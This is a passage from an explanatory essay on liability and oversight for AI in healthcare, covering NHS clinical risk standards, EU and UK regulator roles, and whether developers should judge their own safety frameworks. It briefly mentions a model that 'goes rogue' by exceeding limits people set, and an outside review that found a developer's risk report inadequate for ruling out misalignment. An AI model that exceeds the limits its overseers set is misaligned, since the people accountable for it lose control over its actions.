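These contracts also don't settle what happens to an injured patient, who never signed them. Singhal reports that a revised EU directive on defective products now covers AI systems and treats the companies that provide them as manufacturers, so more companies can be liable. In the United States, Kierans and colleagues argue, even voluntary standards can affect a negligence case, because courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was usual. They cite a 1932 ruling on a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but the court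 found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its model often dropped medicines from long records might not be able to excuse its failure to disclose this by showing that its competitors didn't disclose such problems.

### The two NHS standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has divided the work of managing clinical risk between suppliers and hospitals since 2009. Its standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

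A manufacturer has to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents up to date and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, asks for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a log that follows each hazard from discovery to monitoring. These documents have to be good enough for the hospital to make its own informed risk assessment.

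Both assessments are necessary because each can uncover problems that the other would miss. The builder might have logged that the comparison program relies on up-to-date pharmacy records, and the hospital might know that one of its wards enters changes only at night. They would need both facts to work out that the program can miss a drug that a doctor prescribed in the afternoon.

The review explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. This is less binding than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a guide for developers, suggests by calling compliance "legally required". Under new legal powers that came into force in July 2025 and February 2026, future versions will probably be mandatory, possibly for software suppliers as well. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a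 consultation on revising both standards.

NHS England acknowledges that the current versions of the standards do not adequately address AI. It mentions "ambient voice technologies", which are similar to the discharge assistant in that they typically listen to a consultation and draft the notes. All 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and other experts identified important gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. The groups wanted to keep the standards compulsory but thought current compliance checks were too weak.

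For a product built on a language model, the most obvious gap in the two standards is that they define no separate role for the model developer. The software company counts as the manufacturer and the hospital as the deploying organisation. The software company's clinical safety officer therefore has to account for a model that nobody at the company can inspect, and the standards give the officer no right to demand anything from the developer. A future version could require manufacturers to get certain information from their model suppliers, much as Article 25 does. This would work only if developers agreed to provide the information or a regulator could make them.

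### Sector regulators and a national AI regulator

Sector regulators understand particular uses of AI but usually have no authority over general-purpose models. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would be responsible for the safety of an AI system that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping.

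One proposal would give national AI regulators three jobs. They would oversee people's direct use of general-purpose models, for example to influence elections. They would look for dangers that could affect many sectors at once. They would also advise the sector regulators, which would continue to assess products in their own fields. If a sector regulator found a problem that could spread beyond its field, it would tell the national AI regulator, which would alert others at home and abroad.

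In the hospital example, a medical regulator would assess the assistant. If the medical regulator found that a new model version dropped items from long lists, the national AI regulator could warn authorities that supervise insurers or law firms using the same model. Without such a link between regulators, each authority might have to discover the flaw itself.

The EU divides responsibility in a somewhat similar way. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises an application if the same company or group made both the application and the model, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own regulators. National authorities are responsible for most other applications. A national authority would therefore normally supervise the hospital assistant, while the AI Office would supervise its model. In an investigation of the missing blood thinner, the national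 authority could establish what happened in the hospital but might need the AI Office's help to find out what had changed in the model.

### Whether developers should judge themselves

Giving developers duties does not settle who decides whether they have done enough. In a November 2026 essay, Singhal objects that a developer currently selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. California requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, but the developers still write them.

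Singhal traces a model's behavior to four human sources: its training data, people's rankings of its answers, the principles its developer wrote for it, and the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A model that "goes rogue" has exceeded a limit that people set, in a situation they didn't foresee. Blaming the model draws attention away from those people. Singhal uses the term "conscience fallacy" for the belief that a system is safe because its developer has installed a conscience in its most visible part.

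Ryan and colleagues fear that the doctor will be blamed, while Singhal fears that the model will be. Both could easily happen after the same accident. The hospital might discipline the pharmacist and the developer might retrain the model, while nobody asks why the builder switched to a new version without testing it.

Good evidence supports the objection to self-assessment. METR found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Developers' thresholds also leave out harms that matter greatly to other people, such as the death of one patient. Singhal points out that the international definition of safety refers to the risk society is willing to tolerate, which a company can't determine by itself.

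The essay makes a conceptual argument. It doesn't measure how well developers' safeguards work, and Singhal explicitly leaves that question open. Singhal also concedes that safeguards in the model are necessary, that the model's capabilities are a reasonable place to start, and that developers' practice is moving beyond the model.

The case for placing duties on developers is strong too, because nobody else can retrain a closed model or withdraw it everywhere. Kierans and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model's underlying capabilities can make it dangerous whatever its intended use, and a hospital can do nothing about those capabilities. They would also hold developers responsible for harm that others cause with their models, by analogy with nuclear operators, who are liable for what third parties do if the operator's security was inadequate. Singhal adds that a flaw in any of the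 four sources can reach every deployment of the model at once, so a correction by the developer should also reach them all.

The two positions are compatible if the developer does the work and someone else decides whether it is good enough. The NHS standards already divide the task this way for applications, where the builder writes the hazard log and the hospital makes its own assessment. An equivalent for models would need an outside body that could set limits, see confidential evidence and publish its conclusions without the developer's permission.

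Singhal's remedy for secretive developers goes too far. Singhal would hold a developer that kept its methods closed accountable for every reported effect of its model, and would require it to prove that the model did not cause a reported harm. Suppose the assistant omitted the blood thinner because its search never fetched the right page. The developer couldn't prove this, because the hospital and the builder hold the records. It would be fairer to make each organisation account for what it controls: the developer for changes to the model, the builder for the search and the prompts, and the hospital for the pharmacist's workload.

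Singhal also proposes that incident reports record who made the decisions involved, as well as what the model did. This would be easy to adopt now. The report on the missing blood thinner would then name the model version, the person who approved the switch to it, and the manager who decided that two hours were enough to check 60 lists.
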